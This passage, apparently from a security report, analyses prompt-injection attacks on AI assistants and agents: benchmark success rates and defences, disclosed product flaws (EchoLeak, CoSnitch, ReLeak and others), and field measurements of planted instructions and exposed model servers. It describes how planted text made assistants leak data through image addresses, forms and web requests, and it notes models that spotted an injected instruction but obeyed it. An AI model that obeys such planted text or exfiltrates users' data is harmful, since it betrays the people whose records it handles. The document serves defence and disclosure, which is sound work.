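Newer models have done far better. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives results from a Gray Swan benchmark with 19 scenarios, developed with the UK AI Security Institute. A single attack attempt succeeded 0.1% of the time against Mythos Preview and about 18% of the time against Opus 4.6. After a hundred attempts, the rate for Mythos Preview was still close to zero. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an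 external Gray Swan benchmark.

In July, Anthropic described Claude Opus 5 as nearly immune to prompt injection in the company's own software. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios in which the model operated a web browser. In a more general Gray Swan test that allowed 15 attempts, the attack success rate was 2.0% for Opus 5, compared with 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8.

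The improvement is real, but "solved" overstates it. If attacks worked in 2.3% of such scenarios, a random sample of 129 would still contain no successes about one time in twenty. Attackers can also look for scenarios unlike any of the 129. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns, about its own alignment tests, that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. Opus 5 is no longer Anthropic's newest model, and the company has continued to test for prompt injection, most recently with Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. Mowshowitz (2026) reviews that model's system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

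Other developers have published less. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported that attacks typed directly into the chat seldom succeeded against GPT-5.6, but attacks through tools and outside content succeeded more often. A referral letter would reach the clinic's assistant as outside content. According to VentureBeat, Google's system card for Gemini 3 gave no absolute rates, so outside tests such as NTBench are more informative about Google's models.

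Public competitions also provide evidence, because they attract many people who try whatever they can think of. Hofer and colleagues cite a large recent competition in which agents from every model family were still vulnerable, although attacks did not transfer easily between open models and the leading commercial ones. Competitions are useful for finding out whether any attack works, but their success rates are harder to interpret because they depend on how many people entered and how long they persisted.

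### What happens after many attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred independent attempts (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The risk to the clinic is the same whether one stranger sends a hundred letters or a hundred strangers send one each.

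The published figures show that, in every row of the table, repetition helped the attacker less than predicted by the formula, which assumes independence.

| Test | Success in one attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, wrong answers in NTBench | 15.9% | 3 | 41% | 33.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
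| Claude Opus 4.6, without safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | over 99.9% | 78.6% |

The likely reason is that some cases are much easier than others. If one clinic in a hundred had an assistant that obeyed every letter and the other 99 had assistants that obeyed none, the average success rate would be 1%. An attacker who picked one clinic at random and sent it a hundred letters would still have only a 1% chance of success. Real tests fall somewhere between this extreme and the case where each attempt has an independent chance of success. Resending the same text may also achieve nothing if the model's answers involve little randomness.

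Repetition can also help an attacker more than the formula predicts. Attackers reuse wordings that work, and an attacker who learns from each failure has a better chance on the twentieth attempt than on the first. A success rate measured with fixed texts does not include this learning.

For text that many agents will read, such as a review on a shopping website, the expected number of successes is often more useful than the chance of at least one. An attack that works on 1% of agents will succeed against an average of 100 out of 10,000, so even a low success rate can be worthwhile for an attacker. Unlike the formula, this average holds even if the attempts aren't independent.

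The meaning of a success rate also depends on whether it counts attempts or scenarios. Digital Applied (2026), summarising Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, gives a success rate of 0.41% for adapted attacks on coding agents, down from 2.09% for Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. If 0.41% were the chance that a single attempt succeeds, there would be a 56% chance that at least one of 200 independent attempts succeeds. If it were the share of scenarios in which at least one of the 200 attempts succeeded, the model would be very hard to attack.

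Hofer and colleagues' results for GPT-5 raise the same question. They report a success rate of about 5%, and a 30% rate of at least one success in four attempts. But if each attempt has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of four succeeds cannot exceed 20%, even if no two attempts ever succeed on the same task. The two figures must therefore measure somewhat different things, and neither can be calculated from the other.

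### Protection and lost usefulness

A clinic that wants to reduce the risk can choose a model trained to resist injections, put a detector in front of it, or restrict what the agent may do. Training appears to interfere least with the agent's ordinary work. Claude Haiku 4.5, on which the fixed attack rarely worked, completed 70.2% of its ordinary AgentDojo tasks with no defence added. But resistance that comes from training can be narrow, as Meta-SecAlign's results show, and attackers who have the weights can often overcome it. Narisetty and colleagues cite tests in which such attackers succeeded at least 80% of the time against StruQ, an earlier method of training models to resist injections. Against SecAlign, another such method, they succeeded 46% of the time on one set of tests and 88% on a second.

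Detectors performed worst in Ma and colleagues' comparison. PIGuard and ProtectAI also removed harmless text that agents needed, so agents completed between a quarter and a half fewer ordinary tasks on every model. With GPT-4o-mini, the adapted attack succeeded 52.4% of the time without a defence and 28.0% with PIGuard. With PIGuard, the clinic's assistant would complete at least a quarter fewer ordinary tasks, in exchange for stopping about half of the attacks that would otherwise succeed.

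Restricting actions gave much better protection, though its drawbacks varied widely. Progent, one such defence, checks every tool call against rules about which tools the agent may use and what details it may give them. A language model writes the rules for each task. Progent's designers reported that it cut attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a company that makes security tools for agents, tested it independently on Qwen2.5-7B and found that attack success fell from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack adapted to fool the model that writes the rules was no more successful, at 2.6%.

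They caution against reading too much into this, because they tried only one adapted attack on one weak model, and the attack's disguise may have made the planted text less persuasive to the agent. Ma and colleagues' automatic attack did better, with a 7.7% success rate against Progent on GPT-4o-mini, but that is still far below its 28% against PIGuard.

The two teams' results differ more on how much Progent impairs the agent's performance. In Narisetty and colleagues' test, Progent lowered the share of tasks completed under attack from 45% to about 26%, and each task needed about 15 times as many calls to a language model. Ma and colleagues found that the share of tasks completed fell by at most seven percentage points when there was no attack. Narisetty and colleagues used the same small model to run the agent and to write Progent's rules, which may explain much of the difference.

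CaMeL, which tracks where each piece of data came from, was the most effective defence overall in Ma and colleagues' tests, but it also reduced usefulness the most on four of the five models. Its designers had reported a modest loss, with 77% of tasks completed under attack compared with 84% for an unprotected agent, but they used o3, an OpenAI model built for reasoning. An agent that must plan before it reads anything probably benefits more than most from a capable model.

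Adding a defence to a model that is already resistant can do more harm than good. DRIFT reduced the share of ordinary tasks that Claude Haiku 4.5 completed from 70.2% to 45.6%, although the fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time without it. Protection against an adapted attack would be a better reason to install DRIFT, but it would still stop the model from completing many ordinary tasks in order to prevent a rare successful attack.

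The tests support protecting the clinic's records from theft with both a resistant model and restrictions on its actions. Restrictions cannot keep a wrong fasting time out of a summary, so the clinic has to rely mostly on the model's training to prevent that. NTBench found this training to be much weaker against such changes.

### Why the rates do not make a league table

In 2026 tests, prompt injection attacks on Claude Opus 5 had success rates of 0% in a browser, 2.0% after 15 attempts in Gray Swan's test, 7.5% for wrong actions on AgentDojo and 19.2% for wrong answers in language tasks. These results do not contradict one another, because the test conditions differed. Anthropic's description of the model as nearly immune applied to its own software, while Gong and colleagues used the model through its API, with no added defence and little time to reason. The attackers also had different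 goals and different numbers of attempts.

Progent's three rates of 1.0%, 4.2% and 7.7% likewise come from different models and attacks. Comparing the 1.0% for Progent with the 2.6% for DRIFT cannot show which defence would work better on the clinic's assistant, because the first figure comes from Progent's designers and the second from Ma and colleagues' test on GPT-4o-mini.

Comparisons within one test are much safer. The fall from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5 is meaningful because both figures come from Gray Swan's test with the same number of attempts. Even so, which model ranks higher can depend on what the attacker wants, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5. A clinic choosing between two models would do better to test both on its own kinds of letters and requests, with its own tools and permissions, than to compare their system cards.

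## Flaws that researchers found in products

In January 2025, Aim Labs, the research group of a security company, told Microsoft that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak a company's confidential data. Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions by searching their mail, files and chats. Microsoft finished patching the flaw in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, and Aim Labs published it in June as EchoLeak. Companies were already using Copilot, with Microsoft's own defences in place, whereas the offices in AgentDojo were mock ones.

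In coordinated disclosure, a researcher demonstrates a flaw, reports it privately to the vendor, and publishes after the vendor has fixed it. The delay gives criminals less chance to use the flaw while it still works, and the prospect of publication gives the vendor a reason to fix it quickly. The vendor may also enter the flaw in CVE, a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, usually with a severity score out of 10. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot, scored 9.3. Customers had nothing to install because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft made the entry for transparency, according to the copy of its advisory in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025).

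Researchers sometimes publish a flaw before it is fixed. PromptArmor, a security firm, reported a flaw in the AI assistant of the note-taking service Notion on 24 December 2025. It later published the flaw, describing it as unpatched and listing settings that users could change to protect themselves in the meantime.

### Data that leaves in the address of an image

Planted text could make a clinic's AI assistant put a blood test result into the web address of an image. The patient's browser requests the image as soon as the answer appears, and the server that receives the request can save the address, including the test result.

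Ravia (2025) explains in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* that an attacker only had to email an employee to exploit EchoLeak. The email stayed in the mailbox until the employee asked Copilot a question that it seemed relevant to. Copilot's search then put the email into the same context as the company's own documents, and the model followed the instructions in it.

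Microsoft had defences against prompt injection in Copilot, but an attacker's email could get past them. The detector for injected text let the email through because the message read like ordinary instructions to an employee. Copilot deleted links to outside websites from its answers, but it missed some ways of writing a link. The browser loaded images only from approved sites, but one of these, a Microsoft Teams service, would fetch outside addresses on request. *EchoLeak* (2025), an academic case study, notes that an attacker who got past only the detector and the link filter would still have needed the employee to click on something.

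Superhuman is an email program with an assistant that can summarise recent messages. PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* describes an attack in which a stranger's unopened email made the assistant send the contents of other emails, some of them legal, financial or medical, to an online form. A single answer leaked parts of more than 40 emails. Superhuman loaded images only from approved sites, but Willison traced the leak to its approval of a Google address that also hosts Google Forms, which can store text sent in a web address. In April 2026, three months after the Superhuman report, PromptArmor told OpenAI that the company's agent Codex leaked emails into a Google form in the same way.

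*SearchLeak* (June 2026), by the security firm Varonis, found a similar flaw in the search function of Microsoft 365 Copilot. Bing, Microsoft's search engine, was on the approved list, and its image search would fetch a picture from any address it received. Copilot turned images in its answers into harmless text only after it had finished writing, and by then the browser had already sent the request.

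These approvals were sensible if judged only by whether a reputable company owned the site, but Teams, Google Forms and Bing all have features that store or pass on text from anyone who sends it. Someone reviewing such a list has to check what each site will do with a request, which takes much longer than recognising its owner.

Grafana's software displays a company's measurements, from server loads to financial figures, and includes an AI assistant. In April 2026, Noma Security published a flaw in the software that it called GrafanaGhost. Grafana had forbidden images from outside sites, but SecurityWeek's *GrafanaGhost* reports that the function checking image addresses had a bug, so an image request could carry company data to an attacker's server.

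How much an attacker gains depends on what the assistant can read. PromptArmor found the same weakness with images in Grammarly, which belongs to the same company as Superhuman. The weakness mattered less in Grammarly because the assistant seemed to read only the open document and the user's questions, so it rarely handled private data and a stranger's text at the same time. The company's newer agent, Superhuman Go, reads web pages and connects to email, payment and project-management services. Text on a public review site could make it leak financial figures from the user's inbox.

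### Mailboxes and forms that anyone can write to

Companies use Copilot Studio, another Microsoft product, to build their own agents. The security firm Zenity used it to copy a flagship example of the product, an agent that the consultancy McKinsey had built. The researchers then sent their copy an email with planted text. According to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025), the agent could reply with customer data. The attack didn't need an image because the agent could already send email. This kind of leak is harder to prevent than one caused by a bug in an image filter, because the company wants the agent to answer emails.

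Zenity's result concerns the platform. It does not show that McKinsey's own agent leaked anything or had the same permissions.

Businesses also use agents to sort or follow up enquiries that potential customers submit through website forms. ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* (2025) describes how researchers at Noma hid commands in the description field of a form that fed Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for agents. The commands could expose customer records, and the flaw scored 9.4 out of 10 for severity.

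Seven months later, Capsule Security reported another Agentforce flaw, PipeLeak, which also began with a public enquiry form. CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) covered both PipeLeak and ShareLeak, a similar flaw in Copilot Studio that Capsule reached through forms in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service. In both cases, the agent could send data to a server the attacker controlled. Salesforce's changes after ForcedLeak seem not to have stopped the text in a form from acting as an instruction.

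The clinic would have the same problem with its referral letters. It can check that a letter comes from a known surgeon, but a company looking for new customers can't limit its enquiry form to people it already knows.

### Requests that only seemed to come from the user

SearchLeak started with a link to Microsoft's own website rather than an email or a document. When the victim clicked it, Copilot's search page opened with a request already filled in, and Copilot carried out the request as if the victim had typed it. Varonis counts this as a form of prompt injection, but unlike in the referral letter, the attacker's words arrived as the user's input. Even a model that could perfectly distinguish its user's instructions from retrieved text would therefore have followed them.

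The failure was at least partly one of access control, because Microsoft's software had checked that the user was logged in but not that she had made the request. Web developers have long known of the same mistake in older software, where a link on one site could trigger a payment or a password change on another. They fixed it by making the second site check where each request came from.

Varonis had already found this weakness in Copilot Personal, the consumer version, and called it Reprompt. The researchers were surprised that it also worked in the business version, which was supposed to have additional safeguards. In August they published another flaw in the consumer version. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes how they found it by asking Copilot why a link could not run a request automatically. Copilot explained the protections in detail and mentioned an undocumented setting, which worked.

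With that setting, one click was enough to search any services the victim had connected to Copilot, such as Gmail, Google Drive and a calendar. In one test, Copilot retrieved an email containing a password. The attack then sent the data out through Copilot's ordinary ability to open web pages, so it did not need an image. The researchers also found that a web page could add instructions to Copilot's permanent memory when a user asked Copilot to summarize it. Changing the user's password did not remove these instructions, and Copilot would use them in every later conversation until the user found and deleted them.

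Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, can run nine built-in tasks when the user clicks on them. In July 2026, Manifold Security showed that the assistant did not check whether a click was real. Constantin (2026) explains in *AI agent security* that any other extension in the browser could fake a click and have Claude read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar. The attacker did not have to write any instructions for the model. Manifold rated the flaw as high severity, or critical for users who had allowed the assistant to act without asking.

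An attacker would first have to get a malicious extension into the victim's browser, which is harder than sending an email. But Anthropic's success in training its models to resist injections doesn't help here, because the model is correctly performing a genuine built-in task. Unlike prompt injection, this flaw can be fixed completely in ordinary code by verifying the click before starting the task.

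### What the vendors changed

The table compares six of the flaws. All six meet the three conditions for data theft, though in some cases a link or a log entry takes the place of an untrusted document.

| Flaw and date of publication | What the attacker could write | What the assistant could read | How data could leave | What the vendor changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot, June 2025 | An email to an employee | Mail, files and chats | An image address, relayed by Teams | Fixed the service on its own servers |
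| Zenity's Copilot Studio agent, July 2025 | An email to the agent | Customer records | The agent's reply | Apparently added a filter for injected text |
| Superhuman, January 2026 | An email to the user | The user's other emails | An image address that filled in a Google form, or a web search | Disabled the features, then patched them |
| GrafanaGhost, April 2026 | Text in logs and on an outside page | Company measurements and customer data | An image address | Patched the part that displays images |
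| CoSnitch, Copilot Personal, August 2026 | A link, or a page to summarise | Connected mail, files and calendar | Copilot's own web requests | Patched, by a method it has not made public |
| ReLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot, December 2026 | An email to an employee | Mail, files and chats | An image address, a link to a saved file, or code | Patched the three routes separately |

Vendors seldom explain their fixes, so outsiders often have to infer them. In *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*, TechRadar could only speculate about how Microsoft had stopped CoSnitch. Zenity retested its Copilot Studio attack after Microsoft's fix. In an account published by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, it concluded that Microsoft had mainly added a filter that recognised the planted text. This kind of defence did worst against adapted attacks in the laboratory.

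Grafana's patch changed the code that displays images. It stopped the leak that Noma had demonstrated, but it would not make the assistant less likely to follow instructions in a log. Superhuman received a report on a Friday night and first responded on Monday by switching off the vulnerable features, which protected users while the company worked on repairs. It had to issue further patches in January, after PromptArmor reported more findings.

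ReLeak is the clearest evidence that the underlying weakness remains after a patch. The researchers who found EchoLeak, by then working for Cato Networks, found three new ways to steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot with an email that the victim never opened. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), Microsoft patched one in September and the others in November. One attack used code that Copilot ran in an isolated environment, which was supposed to block outgoing traffic but didn't. All three got past Microsoft's defences against injection. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) reports the team's conclusion that "too little progress has been made."

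That judgement is a little harsh if it refers to the exits. A vendor that can't make a model ignore every planted instruction is right to block the exits, and each patch makes the next attack harder. But an assistant has many exits and gets another whenever it gains a feature. Customers asked for web search, saved files and the ability to run code, or at least vendors believed they wanted them.

The rule on permitted readers in Microsoft's FIDES would in principle cover every route by which data can leave the system, but only if the programmer treats every request for an image or a web page as a message. If the designer had applied the rule only to email, the route used in EchoLeak would have stayed open.

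Customers can also limit what an assistant can read. Varonis advises people to connect only the services they use and to review an assistant's access as they would an employee's. This doesn't prevent an attack, but CoSnitch could not have exposed the emails of someone who had never connected her Gmail account to Copilot.

### How much a disclosure proves

A demonstration followed by a patch is good evidence that a flaw was real, but it doesn't show how often criminals used it. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that Microsoft said nobody had exploited EchoLeak before the fix. Varonis saw no sign that anyone had used CoSnitch, and Noma's researchers told eSecurity Planet that they had not seen GrafanaGhost used in an attack (*GrafanaGhost Flaw Allows Silent Data Exfiltration*).

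These assurances differ in strength. Microsoft runs Copilot and can search its own records for requests that resemble EchoLeak, though it has not published how it searched. Varonis cannot search the records of all Copilot users. It argues that CoSnitch's web requests look just like Copilot's normal ones and that the change to the memory leaves nothing in the logs that security software would flag. If so, Varonis would probably have seen no evidence even if attacks had occurred. Microsoft learned of the flaw in December 2025 and patched it eight months later, so an attacker who found it independently would have had plenty of time to exploit it.

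Reports about disclosed flaws often confuse demonstrations with attacks. *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) has a headline that calls ReLeak a "campaign" that "looks to steal data from victims", although it was the work of security researchers who knew of no victims. The OECD's database of AI incidents contains similar mistakes in entries that an AI system wrote. *GrafanaGhost AI Vulnerability Enables Silent Data Exfiltration* classifies the flaw as realised harm, and the entry on Capsule's findings, *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce*, describes the flaws as "exploited in practice". The OECD warns readers not to treat the entries as its official view, but anyone who used the database to count attacks would be counting researchers' tests.

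The published cases are also a poor sample of AI products. Four of the six flaws in the table are in Microsoft products, possibly only because more researchers examine them. A flaw in Copilot makes the news because it affects thousands of companies, but one in a single clinic's assistant would get little attention. Researchers who test a product and find nothing rarely publish that result. Without knowing how many products they tested, nobody can calculate what share are vulnerable.

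Counting CVE entries can also mislead, because it makes vendors that disclose more flaws look less secure. Microsoft assigned a CVE number to ShareLeak, which Claw Times says Capsule considered "highly unusual" for an injection flaw in a platform for building agents. When Capsule published, Salesforce had not assigned a CVE number to PipeLeak or issued a public advisory.

The Next Web points out that Microsoft called SearchLeak critical although its severity score was only 6.5, which reflects the need for the victim to click. The score measures how easily an attack works and how much damage it could do, not how likely anyone is to try it.

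Most of these researchers work for companies that sell protection against the flaws they publish. Ravia's account of EchoLeak ends by recommending Aim Labs' own product, and calls the flaw the first practical attack on a language-model application that criminals could use. Willison (2025) describes it as an extended variant of an attack that researchers had already shown in a dozen products. Both descriptions can be right if EchoLeak was new in requiring no click or special request from the user, but someone who read only the company's report would overestimate how new it was. Office 365 for IT Pros expresses an instinctive suspicion of such reports, after too many overhyped ones, but calls Zenity's sobering.

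Vendors have the opposite incentive, and Noma and Grafana gave incompatible accounts of GrafanaGhost. Noma said that the attack worked silently, without any action by the user beyond normal work. Grafana's head of security replied that the user would have had to tell the assistant repeatedly to follow malicious instructions in the logs, even after the assistant had pointed them out. According to a summary on daily.dev, Noma insisted that the attack took fewer than two steps and showed the user no warning.

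Both companies agree that the code for displaying images had a flaw, which Grafana fixed quickly, so there was a real way for data to get out. It is much less certain that the assistant would have obeyed the planted text so readily, and outsiders can't settle that disagreement by repeating the attack because the software has been patched. Bradley Smith, a security executive at BeyondTrust, told SecurityWeek that the danger depended heavily on how each company had set up Grafana, including whether it had turned on the AI features and whether its network restricted outgoing traffic.

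## Incidents and measurements in the field

The attacks on Copilot and Agentforce used text that researchers had written and planted themselves. To find out how often other people plant such text, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web pages, about half of the October 2025 edition of the public archive Common Crawl. They searched for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, such as orders to disregard earlier instructions, and found 27,860 matches. More than half were harmless, often because the page was a tutorial or an article about prompt injection. The remaining 12,075 were planted instructions, found on 9,676 pages.

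This is about one page in 124,000. If the clinic's assistant read a thousand random web pages a day, it would encounter a planted instruction about once every four months. It would probably encounter fewer in practice, because the instructions were rarer on the most popular sites. The true number of planted instructions is higher, however, because the search could find only phrases on its list. It missed most instructions in other languages, any inside images, and any that a site shows to AI agents but not to the archive's crawler.

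### Who plants instructions, and why

The websites' operators wrote about 81% of these instructions. Many were in HTTP headers, technical information that a server sends with a page and browsers never display. People who post on someone else's platform, such as employers advertising jobs, wrote another 18%. User comments, the closest equivalent to a stranger's letter arriving at the clinic, made up only 2%.

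Khodayari and colleagues added about 3,300 instructions found by searching two databases of internet-connected machines, then sorted the full set by purpose. Some instructions had more than one.

| Apparent purpose | Instructions |
|---|---|
| Make the model produce nonsense or stop working | 8,894 |
| Prevent reuse of personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Reveal whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 |
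| Promote a product, website or person | 1,521 |
| Steal data | 13 |
| Unclear | 2,632 |

Most of this looks like a dispute between website owners and the operators of programs that collect their pages. Even the instructions to produce nonsense, which the researchers class as offensive, were largely aimed at those programs. Nine of the 13 attempts at theft targeted the model's system prompt, and four targeted other secrets. Another 157 instructions were meant to make an agent run commands, some of which would have deleted files or databases.

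Google searched several editions of the same archive and had its Gemini model sort the matches before people checked them. It found pranks that changed an assistant's tone, requests to add context to a summary, advertising, and attempts to keep AI agents away. It found few attempts to steal data, and the example it published was a website owner's experiment. Google saw little use of the more advanced methods researchers had published in 2025.

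The malicious instructions increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google did not publish the numbers behind this percentage, which could mean a rise from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* described the web as "slowly but surely filling up" with traps for AI agents. Even if the total had grown by a third since October 2025, fewer than one page in 90,000 would contain an instruction of the kind that Khodayari and colleagues counted, and most of those instructions would not be malicious.

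The archive also leaves out most social media and everything behind a login. It contains no emails, shared documents or customer enquiry forms, which researchers used to attack Copilot and Agentforce. An attacker who wants a company's records has little reason to put instructions on a public page and wait for an assistant with access to those records to read it, so these counts are a poor guide to attacks on particular organisations.

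### How often planted instructions work

Khodayari and colleagues took 100 of the instructions, with the pages they came from, and asked 13 models to summarise each page in four formats. When the models received only the page's text, they followed the planted instruction 3.9% of the time. The smallest models followed it 8% of the time.

When the models received the page's HTML code, the rate fell to 1.1%, probably because the code reveals that a passage is hidden from human readers. The models also failed to give a usable answer in 20% of these runs, mainly because the code was too long for some of them, and these failures explain part of their apparent resistance. In six runs across the whole experiment, a model pointed out the planted instruction but still obeyed it.

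These models had no tools, so the worst possible outcome was a bad summary. The test shows that crude instructions occasionally work on models that don't filter them, but it cannot measure how often one of these pages has made a real agent send an email or delete a file.

### A fivefold rise in detections

Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) describes a much faster increase. Check Point sells software that looks for malicious text in the prompts its customers' AI systems receive. Its detection rate for long malicious prompts rose roughly fivefold between March and May 2026, to almost 1%, while the rate for short ones barely changed. Text planted in a document usually reaches a model as part of a long prompt, so Check Point thinks indirect prompt injection has become a practical threat.

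That may be right, but the figures have other possible explanations. The report's chart appears to give separate rates for short and long prompts, whereas the summary Check Point Research published in July describes the 1% as a share of all observed prompts. If the summary is right, some of the rise may be due only to customers' agents reading more long documents, which Check Point says happened. A more sensitive detector, or customers testing their own defences, could also have raised the rate. And a detection means that software flagged a piece of text as suspicious, so it doesn't show that the text was malicious or that the model obeyed it.

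Check Point cites the 15,300 instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found as evidence that such attacks have moved into "routine use". But more than a fifth of those instructions came from the two databases, where the researchers had searched for pages that contained them, and thousands were only requests that AI systems not reuse a page. Khodayari and colleagues call prompt injection on web pages "not yet a dominant threat". Check Point also cites ten cases that are better evidence of criminal intent. In these, researchers confirmed that somebody had planted instructions to commit fraud, destroy data or steal keys.

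### Counting model servers without a login

Ollama, a free program for running language models on one's own machine, normally accepts requests only from that machine. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* that Ollama does not ask for a password, so if an owner opens the server to the internet, anyone who finds it can use its models and add others.

Estimates of the number of such servers range from about a thousand to over 300,000. In September 2025, the security group Cisco Talos found 1,139 through Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, from the newsletter insecurestack, reports that the same query returned over 25,000 seven months later. The increase is probably partly due to Shodan getting better at recognising Ollama. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports 175,108, found in a joint project with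 Censys, a company that scans the whole internet. ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerability in Ollama May Expose Over 300,000 Publicly Accessible Instances* (2026) takes its figure from an estimate by the security firm Cyera. The most recent count, by the security firm Rapid7, is 7,675.

| Who counted | When | What the number covers | Servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco Talos | September 2025 | Results of one Shodan query | 1,139 |
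| insecurestack | April 2026 | Results of the same query | Over 25,000 |
| SentinelLABS and Censys | Over 293 days | Every server seen at least once | 175,108 |
| Cyera | May 2026 | Estimate published with a flaw in Ollama | Over 300,000 |
| Rapid7 | 10 November 2026 | Open servers found in one scan | 7,675 |

The SentinelLABS figure is high partly because it includes many servers that were online only briefly. The project saw 36% of them just once. About 23,000 servers, or 13%, appeared more than a hundred times and accounted for 76% of all sightings. This smaller group is a better measure of how many servers an attacker could rely on finding.

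The methods differ so much that the drop from 25,000 in April to 7,675 in November does not mean that owners have been closing their servers. The country rankings also differ, with Germany first in Rapid7's scan but third in insecurestack's, after China and the United States.

Wider counts of AI software are even harder to interpret. *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers Run A Release* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Censys found 267,915 servers exposing AI-related software in July 2026, 63% more than nine months earlier. But a server can be reachable from the internet and still require a password, and Censys warns that exposure alone doesn't prove that a system is vulnerable. The largest group, 113,926 servers, runs n8n, a program that connects AI models to services such as Slack and Google Drive and stores the keys to them. Censys could read the version number on 89% of these servers, and 76%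 of those, or roughly 77,000, were running a version with a critical flaw. Whether an outsider could exploit the flaw on a given server depends on how its owner set it up.

Paganini (2026), in *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem*, reports that the company Mysterium VPN scanned 36,769 AI services and found that only 2% had an HTTP login, a password check that the web server makes before it sends anything. Some of the other 98% may still have been protected, since many programs send their own login page or require a key with each request.

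### What is behind an open port

Many exposed Ollama servers probably contain nothing secret. If the owner has only downloaded a free model, a stranger who uses it takes computing time and electricity but learns only what is already public. The danger is much greater if the model was fine-tuned on private messages, or if the server belongs to an application that can search private documents.

SentinelLABS found that 48% of the servers advertised "tool-calling" and described these servers as able to run code and use other systems. This probably overstates the danger, because a model can only request a tool call, and the figure does not show how many of the servers were connected to an application that would carry out the request.

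A more careful measurement exists for servers that do provide tools. Many AI systems reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 28,715 possible MCP servers from two search engines, sent each one the standard opening message, and received valid replies from 7,973. They checked 100 of these by hand and found one mistake, so the count is fairly reliable for servers that the search engines could find.

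About 41% of the 7,973 servers (3,233) let anyone use their tools without logging in. Zhou and colleagues examined a random sample of these and found that most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. But one belonged to a company that had meant to keep it internal. Anyone who connected to it needed no prompt injection to search more than 5,000 customer records, including names, telephone numbers and home addresses.

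A login does not guarantee protection either. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 MCP servers that used OAuth, a common system that lets a user give one program limited access to an account on another. All 119 had at least one flaw, and some flaws could have let an attacker take over accounts. However, the researchers had excluded many other servers, including 316 that they could not test because of strict company access controls. The excluded servers were probably better protected than average, so the result does not mean that every MCP server with a login is insecure.

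Counts of tool servers also go out of date quickly. *Exposed by Design* (2026) describes four scans in July 2026. One confirmed 464 active MCP servers, but 193 of them had disappeared three days later. The four scans together found about 640, while Censys had estimated over 21,000 MCP-related addresses in May. Scanning a particular company's own addresses would show more about whether it is exposed than these counts do.

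### What visitors do when they find one

Rapid7 also looked at the lists of models on the 7,675 open Ollama servers and found signs on 4,209 of them (55%) that an outsider had been there. On 3,091 servers, the list included entries that seemed to be markers left by visitors, sometimes with the server's own address in the name. On 1,817, somebody had loaded a model from a bare numerical internet address. These signs are stronger evidence than an open port because they suggest that strangers had changed something on the machine. They don't show whether the strangers took any data, or whether the markers came from many people or a few automated programs.

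Security researchers also study visitors by setting up decoys, called honeypots. Lenhard (2026), in *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network*, describes 14 servers made to look as if a mistake in their settings had left their language models free to use. The first malicious request arrived within five hours. Over four weeks from late October, the decoys received 426,832 requests from 11,312 internet addresses.

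Only about 6% of the addresses, though still almost 700, ever asked a model to generate anything. Roughly three-quarters of the requests were for inventory information, such as which models or software versions were installed. Reporting 426,832 attacks would therefore be misleading, because most visitors only gathered information. But an attacker has to gather that information before choosing a target.

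The security firm Wiz set up decoys that imitated MCP servers and LiteLLM, a program that forwards requests to various companies' models. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that intruders tried to steal passwords and keys, run their own commands and mine cryptocurrency. Some also tried prompt injection. Intruders have done most of these things to ordinary servers for years.

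Decoy systems can prove that attackers are active, but they can't measure damage because they hold nothing of value. They also attract people who scan the whole internet for easy targets, while an attacker who had already chosen a specific target, such as a clinic, would have no reason to visit them.

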